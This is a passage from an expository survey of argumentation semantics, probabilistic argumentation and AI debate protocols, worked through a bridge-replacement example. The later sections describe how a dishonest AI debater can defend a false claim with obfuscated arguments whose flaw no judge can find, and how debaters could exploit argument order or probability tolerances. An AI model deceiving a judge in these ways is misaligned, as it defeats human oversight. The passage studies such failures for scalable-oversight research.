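| c with a second finding as strong as s | 0.830 | 0.778 | 0.695 |
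| c with a third such finding | 0.846 | 0.893 | 0.823 |

In the original example, no argument has more than one attacker or more than one supporter. There are therefore no multiple attacks or supports to combine, and all three aggregation functions perform the same subtraction. The difference in the first two rows comes entirely from the influence functions.

Most of the difference arises in the last step. If c had a net support of 0.5 under all three semantics, DF-QuAD would give it a strength of 0.75, quadratic energy 0.60 and the Euler-based semantics 0.589. DF-QuAD moves c half of the way to 1, while quadratic energy moves it only a fifth of the way, because it converts the 0.5 to 0.5²/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.2. The rest comes from the step before, where b's attack halves the strength of the paint theory under DF-QuAD but reduces it much less under the other two, which leaves a stronger objection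 to c.

The near-equality of 0.546 and 0.547 is a coincidence. With a second finding, the two semantics already differ by 0.08. DF-QuAD gives c the highest score with one or two findings, but quadratic energy does with three, because the two aggregate support differently. DF-QuAD's combined support can never exceed 1, and the paint theory subtracts 0.3 from it, so no number of findings could raise c above 0.85. Quadratic energy sums the support without that limit, so enough findings could raise c above 0.85.

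The formulas also contain constants that nobody derived from evidence. Potyka treats the square in quadratic energy as one setting of a parameter p, so that h is N^p/(1 + N^p) for positive N. A larger p reduces the effect of a net support below 1 and increases the effect of one above 1. With p = 1 instead of 2, the paint theory falls to 0.40 and c rises to 0.643, which changes the council's answer by almost 0.1.

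The choice of formula can change the order of the arguments as well as their scores. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy rank b above the paint theory it attacks, while the Euler-based semantics ranks the paint theory above b. A supporter of the graded view could reasonably reply that only the order matters when someone ranks design alternatives with one formula. But the score itself matters if it decides who wins a debate. If the debater defending c wins whenever c ends above 0.6, that debater wins under DF-QuAD and loses under the other two semantics, with the same arguments and the same base scores.

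Despite these differences, all three semantics correct two faults that the bridge example revealed in the accept-or-reject theory. First, deleting the inspection finding, which made no difference to the grounded labelling, brings c below 0.5 in every column. Second, a doubtful objection has less effect than a solid one. If b's base score drops from 0.5 to 0.05, c's strength under DF-QuAD falls from 0.75 to 0.615, close to the 0.60 it would have without the objection.

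A third fault remains because these QBAFs have scores for arguments but none for arrows. Argument b is a weak objection to the paint theory even if it is certainly true, but if b has a base score of 0.95, DF-QuAD cuts the paint theory from 0.6 to 0.03. The council can give b a lower score that reflects relevance as well as truth, but then b would be too weak if it also bore on some other argument. Amgoud and Ben-Naim suggest weights on support arrows as future work for this reason.

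### Two designs from 2026

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, by Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), opens by showing how existing semantics disagree on an example debate about AI and jobs. The claim that the effect on employment remains uncertain has a base score of 0.5. An argument that automation will inevitably cause massive job losses attacks it with a strength of 0.9. Two cautious arguments, with strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, support it. They are that earlier technologies sometimes led to new forms of work and that technology can complement human labour. The Euler-based semantics gives the claim a strength of 0.41, quadratic energy gives 0.37 and DF-QuAD gives 0.19.

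Alfano and colleagues also report 0.62 for a fourth semantics, modelled on neural networks, and conclude that different semantics can give opposite results. But the formula they print for the fourth semantics gives about 0.35. The claim therefore loses strength under all four semantics, and only the size of the loss varies.

Their other examples are more damaging. Take an argument with a base score of 1 and an attacker of strength 1. The Euler-based semantics leaves the argument at 1, and DF-QuAD lowers it to 0. If we add another attacker and a supporter, both of strength 1, DF-QuAD returns the argument to 1, because each side's combined strength is now 1 and the two cancel. Quadratic energy avoids these results but has a problem with large numbers of arguments, because it uses only the difference between the attackers' total strength and the supporters'. Two attackers of strength 1 with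 no supporters lower the argument to 0.2, and so do 1,002 attackers with 1,000 supporters, all of strength 1.

To correct this, Alfano and colleagues make the aggregation function depend on how lopsided the dispute is. They multiply the net support by its own size and divide by the total strength of both sides:

D = N × |N| / (total support + total attack).

The user can instead divide by the larger of the two totals. If all the arguments are on one side, D equals N. If the sides are nearly even, D is close to 0. The influence function, called the double rectified linear unit or double-ReLU, is a straight line with its ends cut off. The final strength is

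w + γD/2,

except that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. The constant γ sets how much attackers and supporters matter compared with the base score, and its standard value is 1.

With these settings, the paint theory has a D of −0.5 and its strength falls to 0.35. The claim c then has 0.8 in support and 0.35 in attack, so D is 0.45²/1.15, or about 0.176, and c gets a strength of 0.588. Dividing by the larger total, 0.8, instead of the sum gives c a strength of 0.627. In the case with 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters, the argument keeps a strength of 0.999. In a test on 600 generated graphs, the new semantics moved the central argument's strength less as the two sides became more even, while the older semantics based on sums moved it by about the same amount however even the sides were.

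The test confirms that the formula behaves as intended, but not that this behaviour is always right. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and we want to know which. After 1,002 heads and 1,000 tails, the odds in favour of 60% are the same as after two heads and no tails, because each tail cancels one head. When pieces of evidence are independent and have equal weight, only the difference between the number for and the number against matters. Proportions, which Alfano and colleagues prefer, suit opinions better, because a nearly even split among 2,002 people suggests that the question is open.

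The straight line also has a drawback. Without the paint theory, two inspection findings of strength 0.8 would give c a D of 1.6 and a strength of 1, so two fallible reports would make it certain that the bridge needs replacing. DF-QuAD would give 0.98 and quadratic energy 0.86, and neither can reach 1 unless an argument in the graph already has that strength.

Munro and colleagues question how DF-QuAD, the Euler-based semantics and quadratic energy all treat attackers and supporters in the same way and then subtract one from the other. Amgoud and Ben-Naim had already noted that this may not suit every dispute. They compare an argument to a chain: breaking one link can be enough to destroy it, but strengthening one link does not make the whole chain strong. Munro and colleagues give the example of a criminal trial, where the presumption of innocence requires the prosecution to prove guilt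 beyond reasonable doubt, so an argument for guilt should not simply cancel an equally strong argument for innocence.

Their "aggregative" semantics therefore have three steps. One function combines the attackers into a single number, another combines the supporters, and a third computes the final strength from these two numbers and the base score. The three common semantics are special cases in which the first two functions are the same.

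In an example from Munro and colleagues, an argument with a base score of 0.5 has attackers of strengths 0.9 and 0.1 and supporters of strengths 0.2 and 0.8. The Euler-based semantics and quadratic energy leave it at 0.5, because each side adds up to 1. DF-QuAD gives 0.47, because it favours the side with the single strongest argument. Munro and colleagues then choose functions that favour the supporters. They multiply the attackers' strengths, which gives 0.09, and count any two supporters with strengths above 0 as 1 together. The third function averages (1 − 0.09 + 1)/2 with the base score, which gives 0.73.

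Multiplying the attackers' strengths lets a weak attacker reduce the effect of a strong one. The attacker of strength 0.9 would count as 0.9 on its own, but with the weak one beside it the attack counts as only 0.09. Munro and colleagues think this is sometimes right, because a foolish argument can damage the credibility of its own side. Human audiences may well react this way. In a debate meant to find the truth, however, adding a bad objection should not weaken a good one. Averaging the strengths has the same fault in a milder form. Taking the maximum avoids it but ignores how many objections there are.

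Separate functions could also account for the order of the arguments. Munro and colleagues consider four attackers, two of strength 0.9 and the others of strengths 0.4 and 0.2. A plain average gives an attack of 0.6 in any order. If the first and last arguments count ten times as much as the middle ones, the attack is 0.35 with the strong arguments in the middle and about 0.85 with them at the ends. This weighting may be a fair model of how listeners respond, but it would reward a debater for timing.

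Munro and colleagues compare 515 such semantics on one illustrative graph. A single example can show how widely the scores range, but not which score is right. The law gives a reason to favour one side in a trial, but there is usually no such reason in a zero-sum debate between two AI systems, and an asymmetric rule would give one debater an advantage before either had made an argument.

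## Treating the strength of an argument as a probability

The gradual semantics give the bridge claim different strengths, and only their formulas define what a strength of 0.75 means. Among claims correctly given a probability of 0.75, about three in four should be true. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017) illustrates the difference with a single unattacked argument. Giving it a preference weight of 0.3 changes nothing, because every extension contains it. Believing it with probability 0.3 means thinking it more likely unsound than sound, and therefore rejecting it.

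Researchers have attached probabilities to argument graphs in two ways. In the constellations approach, the uncertainty is about which arguments and attacks are in the graph. In the epistemic approach, the graph is fixed and the uncertainty is about which of its arguments to believe. Riveret, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation*, cover both in one framework but deliberately leave open how to interpret the probabilities.

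### Uncertainty about the graph

Li, Oren and Norman published a constellations method in 2011. It applies a classical rule to every graph that might be the right one, then adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which an argument is accepted.

In the bridge example, suppose the claim c (the bridge will need replacing within ten years) and the inspection finding s are certainly in the graph. The paint theory a is in it with probability 0.6, and the objection b, that the paint reading came from photographs, is in it with probability 0.5. If a and b are included independently, there are four cases.

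| Other arguments in the graph | Probability | Grounded verdict on c |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | in |
| b only | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | in |
| a only | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | out |
| a and b | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | in |

So c is accepted with probability 0.7. This result depends heavily on independence, which Li, Oren and Norman assume. If everyone who knows of b also knows of a, the chance of a without b drops to 0.1 and c's probability rises to 0.9. If knowledge of the two overlaps as little as possible, c's probability falls to 0.5. Hunter's 2012 version avoids the assumption by giving each possible graph its own probability, which requires estimating more probabilities.

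Even a well-estimated probability of 0.7 leaves out the evidence behind it, such as the cracks in the girders. The approach is better suited to a debater who is unsure which arguments the judge knows or how the judge connects them. Polberg and Hunter give an example with two arguments, A and B, where A may or may not attack B. The probability that both are in the graph and A doesn't attack B is 0.81. Adding the other cases in which each argument is accepted gives 0.91 for A and 0.90 for B, and both can be high because A probably doesn't attack B.

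### Belief in the arguments of a fixed graph

The epistemic approach grew out of work by Thimm in 2012 and Hunter in 2013. *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (Hunter and Thimm, 2014) interprets the probability of an argument as how strongly an agent believes that the argument's premises hold and that its conclusion follows from them.

Formally, the agent has a probability distribution over sets of arguments. P(E) is the probability that the arguments in E are sound and all the others are not, and these probabilities add up to 1. The belief in one argument x is

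P(x) = the sum of P(E) over all sets E that contain x.

With only the arguments a and c, there are four possible sets. If an agent assigns probability 0.1 to the empty set, 0.3 to {a}, 0.6 to {c} and 0 to {a, c}, then P(a) = 0.3 and P(c) = 0.6. The agent accepts an argument if its belief in the argument is above 0.5, rejects it if below 0.5, and is undecided at exactly 0.5, so this agent accepts c and rejects a.

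So far, the agent can believe any combination of arguments, even both an argument and its attacker. Hunter and Thimm therefore study postulates that constrain these beliefs based on the structure of the graph. The main postulates are listed below.

| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Rational | if x attacks y and P(x) > 0.5, then P(y) ≤ 0.5 |
| Coherent | if x attacks y, then P(x) + P(y) ≤ 1 |
| Involutary | if x attacks y, then P(x) + P(y) = 1 |
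| Semi-founded | if x has no attackers, then P(x) ≥ 0.5 |
| Founded | if x has no attackers, then P(x) = 1 |
| Semi-optimistic | if x has attackers, then P(x) ≥ 1 − the sum of their probabilities |
| Optimistic | both founded and semi-optimistic |

Coherence follows if an argument and its attacker cannot both be sound, because the set {a, c} then has probability 0 and the probabilities of the sets containing just one of them add up to at most 1. But coherence does not guarantee that the two exclude each other. An agent who gives probability 0.25 to each of the four sets has P(a) = P(c) = 0.5, which is coherent, yet gives a probability of 0.25 to both being sound.

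The strictest combinations of postulates reproduce the accept-or-reject verdicts. On the bridge graph, optimism requires P(b) = P(s) = 1. Coherence then requires P(a) = 0, and optimism requires P(c) = 1, as in the grounded labelling. Hunter and Thimm see the weaker postulates as more useful for modelling audiences. For example, someone watching a televised debate may doubt an argument that nobody in the studio attacked.

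### What the postulates allow for the bridge

Suppose the council believes b with probability 0.5 and s with probability 0.8. Coherence requires the probability of a to be at most 0.5, but the probability of c can still be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the probability of a.

Semi-optimism adds lower bounds. Now a must be at least 0.5, which makes both a and c exactly 0.5. With these two postulates, the belief in c always equals the belief in b. If the council believed b with probability only 0.05, it would have to believe the paint theory with probability 0.95 and c with probability 0.05. This is poor reasoning, since the weakness of one objection to a theory does not make the theory likely.

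Neither postulate uses the inspection finding. Potyka lists a postulate for support, which requires that P(s) ≤ P(c) if s supports c. The council would then have to believe c with probability at least 0.8 and, by coherence, a with probability at most 0.2. This gives the finding too much weight, because the council may be 80% sure that the inspectors are right about the cracks and still think the bridge could last ten years with them.

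| Postulates, with P(b) = 0.5 and P(s) = 0.8 | P(a) | P(c) |
|---|---|---|
| coherence | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| coherence and semi-optimism | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| coherence and support | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| all three | impossible | impossible |

### Filling in missing beliefs

A council might be willing to state a belief about b and s but not about the rest. Hunter and Thimm complete such partial beliefs with the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the distributions that match the stated beliefs and satisfy the chosen postulates, they take the one with the highest value of

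H(P) = −(the sum of P(E) log P(E) over all sets E).

Entropy is highest when the probability is spread as evenly as possible, so the method commits the agent to as little as possible beyond its stated beliefs. If those beliefs are coherent, exactly one coherent distribution that fits them has the highest entropy. In one of Hunter and Thimm's examples, a user believes one of three arguments with probability 0.4. Beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 in the other two would be coherent, but maximum entropy gives 0.5 to each.

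In the bridge example, coherence alone gives both a and c 0.5. Adding the support postulate gives a 0.2 and c 0.8. The council's answer therefore depends more on the choice of postulates than on the entropy calculation. Thimm showed that maximum entropy with coherence and optimism always reproduces the grounded labelling. For instance, the two arguments about Nixon's pacifism each get 0.5.

Potyka warns that maximum entropy brings strong independence assumptions. All the postulates above restrict only beliefs in single arguments, so the maximum entropy distribution treats the arguments as independent. In the bridge example, with a and c at 0.5 each, it gives a probability of 0.25 that both are sound, although one attacks the other. It also makes s irrelevant to c, so becoming certain that the inspectors were right would not change the probability of c.

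### A judge's credences during a debate

The television viewer is a good model for the judge of an AI debate, who also hears arguments without adding any. Suppose a judge starts with a credence of 0.5 in c and raises it to 0.7 on hearing of the cracks. The opponent then presents the paint theory, and the judge gives it a credence of 0.6. Keeping c at 0.7 would violate coherence, because the two credences would add up to 1.3. The judge has to lower c to 0.4 or less, or reconsider the paint theory.

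The postulates don't determine how much lower c should be, so a judge who drops to 0.05 is as coherent as one who stops at 0.4. They also constrain only the beliefs held at one time. If the first debater replies that the paint reading came from photographs, and the judge believes this with probability 0.5, then a has to fall to 0.5, but c does not have to rise again.

Potyka describes an update rule that can fill this gap. It moves to the nearest set of beliefs that satisfies the constraints, where "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. In his example, a system tries to persuade a user to adopt a goal. At first, the user believes an argument against the goal with probability 0.8, an argument for it with probability 0.1, and the goal itself with probability 0.2. The argument for the goal also attacks the argument against it. When the user agrees with the argument for the goal,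 the system sets the belief in that argument to 0.7, and the update lowers the belief in the opposing argument to 0.3 and raises the belief in the goal to 0.7.

With coherence as the only constraint, the same rule gives an odd result for the judge.

| The judge hears | P(a) | P(b) | Coherent values of P(c) | P(c) after the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, the cracks | – | – | 0 to 1 | 0.7 (the judge's own estimate) |
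| a, the paint theory | 0.6 | – | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| b, the photographs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 |

The reply about the photographs leaves c at 0.4, because that value was already coherent with the lower belief in a. If the judge had heard about the photographs first, the paint theory would never have risen above 0.5, and c would have fallen only to 0.5. The final credence depends on the order of the arguments, so a debater could gain by choosing when to present an argument. DF-QuAD avoids this because it recomputes every strength from the base scores.

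### Epistemic graphs

The postulates apply to every attack in the same way. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2018) instead lets the user write a separate constraint for each influence. A constraint compares a probability, or a sum or difference of probabilities, with a number, and the user can combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not".

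In one of their examples, two passengers, Jack and Jill, wonder whether their train will be on time. Both have the same arguments, a warning that the train usually arrives a little late and a travel app's prediction that it will be on time, but their constraints differ. Jack has found the app unreliable, so his belief in its prediction doesn't affect what he expects. Jill trusts the app and believes the train will be on time as long as she believes the app more than the warning. Her constraint can be written as "if P(app) − P(warning) > 0, then P(on time) > 0.5".

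Epistemic graphs also have a third kind of arrow, for an influence that is neither attack nor support. Suppose a team needs exactly one of two specialists. Adding the first helps if the second is missing but harms if the second is already on the team, so neither label fits.

This freedom lets the council treat b as certainly true but weak, which weighted attacks allowed and gradual semantics did not. Potyka's version of the constraints allows coefficients, so the council could write P(a) ≤ 1 − 0.2 × P(b). Even if it were certain of b, it could then believe a with probability up to 0.8. The council could also replace coherence between a and c with P(c) ≤ 1 − 0.5 × P(a), and the support postulate with P(c) ≥ 0.6 × P(s). If it believes a with probability 0.6 and s with probability 0.8, P(c) must lie between 0.48 and 0.7, and its stated views don't narrow the range further. Potyka shows that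 such bounds are quick to compute when each constraint is a weighted sum of beliefs in single arguments, but that this is no longer guaranteed when constraints mention combinations such as "a and b".

The coefficients are hard to find. Hunter and colleagues leave open where the constraints and probabilities come from, though they expect that machine learning could derive constraints from crowdsourced judgements. Until then, the 0.2 and the 0.6 are invented, just as the attack weights were.

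### How people judged two dialogues about flu vaccines

Polberg and Hunter compared these models with the judgements of ordinary people. They recruited participants online and accepted 80 of 156 responses after checking language skills, attention and comprehension. The accepted responses, 40 for each of two dialogues, came from 69 people, 11 of whom judged both. In the first dialogue, two people discuss whether hospital staff need flu shots, and in the second, whether the flu vaccine is safe for children.

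Each dialogue had five steps. At every step, participants rated their agreement with each statement made so far on a seven-level scale, gave their reasons, and marked which statements were reasons for or against others. Polberg and Hunter converted the levels into probabilities, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree" in steps of 1/6. They counted "don't know" as 1/2.

Most participants used four or more different values during a dialogue, so three labels would have been too few to describe their views. They mostly followed the rational postulate, at a rate that Polberg and Hunter call similar to the 78% another study found for the classical requirement that accepted arguments do not attack one another. They satisfied coherence less often. In the first dialogue, they satisfied semi-optimism up to twice as often as coherence, which suggests that they believed arguments more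 strongly than coherence allows, given their belief in the attackers.

Some had good reasons. One participant agreed both that hospital staff do not need flu shots and that the shots would be good for them, explaining that nobody should force staff to have them. The researchers had intended the second statement as an attack on the first, but the participant read the two as compatible. Such readings were common. No more than half the participants identified all the intended attacks at any step of the first dialogue, and only 30% did at the last step. The judge of an AI debate may likewise not see the attacks in a fixed graph, so scoring the debate on that graph could go wrong before anyone assigns a number.

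The dialogues also changed few minds. In the first, 75% of the 40 participants disagreed at every step with the claim that staff do not need shots and 17.5% agreed at every step, which leaves 3 people who did neither. In the second, 10% switched at least once between agreeing, disagreeing and being undecided on the claim that the vaccine is unsafe. Most of the notable changes there followed false statements. The last speaker correctly said that the children's vaccine no longer contained a mercury-based preservative, and some participants took this as an admission that the preservative had been harmful.

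Polberg and Hunter call the study exploratory, and many people already have firm opinions about its subject, vaccination. The conversion into probabilities may also exaggerate the incoherence. Someone who strongly agrees with a statement and disagrees with its attacker gets beliefs of 1 and 1/6, which add up to more than 1. If "strongly agree" had counted as 0.8, the same answers would have been coherent. The experiment is better evidence that people draw different graphs than that they violate probability theory.

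### Whether 0.75 means 75%

DF-QuAD gave c a final strength of 0.75 and the paint theory 0.30. These add up to 1.05, which violates coherence if the strengths are treated as probabilities. The sums under quadratic energy (1.03) and the Euler-based semantics (1.08) violate it too.

Someone who wants to read strengths as probabilities could answer that coherence is too strict here, since a and c would both be true if the cracks were only in the paint but the bridge's foundations were failing. This is a fair answer, but it exposes an ambiguity in the epistemic approach. Hunter and Thimm define belief in an argument as belief that it is sound, whereas the council wants to know whether a claim is true. A claim can be true even if every argument offered for it is unsound.

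DF-QuAD does pass one simple test in this example, because the strengths of the claim and its opposite add up to 1, as their probabilities should. If we score the opposite claim, that the bridge will not need replacing, the paint theory supports it and the inspection finding attacks it. With a base score of 0.5, the opposite claim has a strength of 0.25, and the original claim has 0.75.

The more serious problem is how the number responds to evidence. In probability theory, evidence changes a credence by Bayes's rule:

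odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose inspectors report cracks in 60% of bridges that will need replacing within ten years and in 20% of those that will not. The ratio is 3, so a credence of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) rises to 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). If they instead report cracks in 50% of the bridges that will not need replacing, the ratio is 1.2 and the credence rises only to about 0.55. The base score of s could be 0.8 in both cases, because it reflects how credible the finding is, not how often sound bridges also have cracks.

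Bayes's rule can also represent the photographs as poor evidence for the paint theory without treating them as evidence against it, which an attack arrow could not do. If photographs suggest "only the paint" almost as often when the steel is cracked as when it is not, the likelihood ratio for the paint theory is close to 1, and reading the photographs that way barely changes the credence in the theory.

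No fixed likelihood ratio reproduces DF-QuAD's results. With a base score of 0.5 and a net support of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives 0.75, just as a ratio of 3 would. If only 5% of similar bridges need replacing within ten years and the council uses 0.05 as the base score, the same net support raises c to 0.525. Bayes's rule gives about 0.14 with a ratio of 3, and would need a ratio of 21 to reach 0.525. In DF-QuAD, a net support of 0.5 moves the strength halfway to 1 from any base score, so the result depends little on how rare the problem is.

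The two probabilistic approaches do not provide the missing likelihood ratios either. A constellation contains the probabilities of graphs, which don't measure how often failing bridges have cracks. In the epistemic approach, a full distribution over sets of arguments determines how likely s is to be sound if c is sound, and if c is not. But the postulates don't determine that distribution, so someone has to provide it. Choosing it by maximum entropy, with s and c treated as independent, gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

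The usual reply is that strength scores are meant to rank options, not to give probabilities. A team choosing between designs can use the scores to see which has the better case without believing that the top design has a 75% chance of being the right choice. Likelihoods are also hard to find for many disputes, since nobody has counted how often such arguments are made for true and for false claims. This is a good defence when the options start out equal and the arguments are of a similar kind.

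The ranking can also be wrong when the base scores differ. The bridge with cracks in its girders has a base score of 0.05, and a second bridge has a base score of 0.5 and no further evidence. DF-QuAD raises the first bridge's score to 0.525, so it ranks that bridge as more likely to need replacing. With a likelihood ratio of 3 for the cracks, Bayes's rule gives the first bridge a probability of only 0.14, far below the second.

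The council's decision is also like a bet. Suppose that setting money aside costs £300,000, and that replacing the bridge without a reserve would cost an extra £1 million. The reserve is worth having if the chance of replacement is above 30%. The council would set the money aside if it treated the strength of 0.525 as a probability, but not if it used the probability of 0.14. A debate that rewards its players by a proper scoring rule also needs real probabilities, because the rule compares each stated number with what happened. One could convert strengths into probabilities by checking how often past claims with each strength came true, but only if there are enough similar claims whose outcomes are known.

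## Debates in which the players state probabilities for subclaims

A base score in a QBAF is set from outside the framework, and nobody gains or loses if it is wrong. In an AI debate, however, a player can state a probability as a move, and the players' reward can depend on its accuracy. This idea grew out of debates in which an honest player could offer nothing better than a probability.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

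Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions under recursive rules and found that a dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could find the few false steps among the many true ones.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is far beyond any known method. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, picks a number X, and splits the claim into two subclaims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one of these subclaims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range.

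Barnes and Christiano also give a method from formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater takes any proposition A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So exactly one of the two subclaims is false, and only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. With a more careful choice of propositions, the debater can split each subclaim again. After ten rounds, exactly one of the 1,024 subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

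An honest opponent can truthfully say only that each subclaim has about a 0.1% chance of being false. This loses under the recursive rules, because the opponent has to pick one subclaim to dispute and will almost always pick a true one. The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long honest one. In both cases, one side says the chance of a flaw is small enough to trust the argument, the other says it is too large, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

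Barnes and Christiano doubt that factoring would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof about the test would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about their physics questions and thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them. The honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two of them, and each already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement on any final claim in these two arguments was between about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which they say is probably unreasonable.

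### A yes-or-no check on a stated probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, let a debater state a probability for every step of a long procedure. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which includes searching for studies, leaving out those with clear flaws, and analysing the rest. Some steps require human judgement. People will disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, for example, so the answer at such a step depends partly on chance.

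The first debater claims that the procedure would end in a "yes" with probability at least 2/3. At each step, this debater states the probability that the answer is "yes", given the answers so far. A random number then sets that step's answer to "yes" with the stated probability. Each debater contributes to the random number without seeing the other's contribution, so neither can control it. The second debater can let the debate continue or stop it and challenge the latest probability. If the second debater never challenges, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

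If the second debater challenges a stated probability, the judge checks it by asking many raters. Suppose the first debater left out a study and stated a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the share of raters who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, the first debater wins, and otherwise the second does. The verdict has only two values, but it settles a claim about a probability. If three in four raters would find a flaw, a first debater who said 99% would lose, and so would one who said 10%.

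Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that if no human judgement's probability shifts by more than some small amount, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by at most K times that amount. They prove that the first debater can then win with probability at least 3/5 if the claim is true. If the probability of a "yes" is below 1/3, the second debater can keep the first debater's chance of winning to at most 2/5. The majority result of 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time. The number of human judgements grows with K² and depends on the number of steps only through K.

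For K = 1, the stated probability has to be within 1/600 of the sampled share, and the formula requires about 20 million samples after a challenge. These numbers make the proof work and are not proposed for an experiment, but they show that checking a probability takes far more work than checking a fact. A tolerance also lets a debater move a stated probability slightly without changing who wins, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

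A more basic limit is that the judge samples opinions. If a debater gives a probability of 0.6 that the cracks in a bridge are only in the paint, a poll can show whether 60% of inspectors would agree that they are, but not whether the claim has a 60% chance of being true.

The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because the first debater has to write out every step and the second can examine them all. It gives up the advantage of recursion, which lets debaters settle a huge argument by exploring a small part of it.

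### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Prover-estimator debate brings recursion back but no longer asks the honest side to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims, the estimator only states probabilities, and whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. In the version of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out these rules:

1. The prover says whether the claim is true or false, and the estimator states a probability that it is true. A random draw with that probability gives "true" or "false", and the prover earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer.
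2. The prover bets on the direction of the estimator's error, by saying that the latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule turns their answers into an answer to the claim, such as "true if most of the subclaims are true".
4. The estimator states a joint distribution, which is a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
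5. A random draw from this distribution picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If the prover bet "too low", it earns the result minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the weight for that round. If it bet "too high", it earns the negative of this, and if it bet "about right", it earns nothing.
6. The prover picks one subclaim. That subclaim becomes the new claim, the estimator's probability for it becomes the new latest probability, and the players return to step 2.
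7. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining claim directly, and the judge's answer takes the place of the random result.

The weights increase over the course of the debate. Whoever runs it fixes a number ρ, the stability parameter, which limits how sensitive the prover's arguments may be to errors about subclaims. With d rounds of splitting, the opening reward has weight 1/ρ^(d+1) and the first bet has weight 1/ρ^d. Each later bet has ρ times the weight of the one before, and the judge's round has weight 1.

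Suppose all three inspection reports on the bridge mention cracks in the steel, and the claim is that at least two of them do. The claim is split once, into one subclaim per report, and ρ is 2, so the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The prover answers "true" and always bets that the estimator is too low. The table gives the prover's average reward for four ways the estimator might play.

| Estimator's probabilities | Opening | Split | Judge | Total |
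|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the claim and for each report | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 for the claim, then 1 for each report | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 for the claim, then 0.7 for each report, independently | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 for the claim, then 0.6 for each report, with errors in pairs | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The estimator loses least by stating its true probabilities from the start. If it understates the claim's probability and then tells the truth about the reports, its statements conflict and the prover collects on the bet. In the last row, the estimator keeps its statements consistent by using a joint distribution in which all three subclaims are true with probability 0.4 and exactly one is true with probability 0.6. The claim still comes out at 0.4, but each report gets a probability of only 0.6. When the judge reads one report and finds the cracks, this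 exposes an error of 0.4 at full weight.

### One false subclaim among ten

The same rules change what happens to an obfuscated argument. Suppose the prover claims that a large number has no factors and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, with a subclaim for each. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator runs the quick test and states a probability of 0 for the claim. It then states that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a probability of 0.9.

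The prover can no longer gain on average by betting. The joint distribution never has all ten subclaims true, so it agrees with the earlier probability of 0. If the prover picks a range and bets "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of 0. Betting "too high" also averages 0. If the prover splits the range into ten again, the estimator can spread the remaining doubt in the same way, giving each smaller range a probability of 0.99, so it never has to find the factor.

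A separate probability for each of the ten subclaims would not be enough. If the estimator gave each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and treated them as independent, the probability that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This conflicts with the 0 it gave the claim, and the prover would benefit from the conflict. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same problem in their own debates. An honest debater may know that two claims cannot both be true without knowing which is false, and giving each a probability of 50% does not express this. They therefore let the debater say that the second claim has no chance of being true if the first is true.

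The calculation also assumes that the prover does not know where the factor is. A prover that had made the number by multiplying two primes could always pick a true range, bet "too low" and gain 0.1. A reader raised the general form of this objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Irving replied that the theory assumes two players with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that a much stronger prover could defeat the estimator. This restriction is serious, but a developer who trains both players can try to meet it.

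### What the theorems promise

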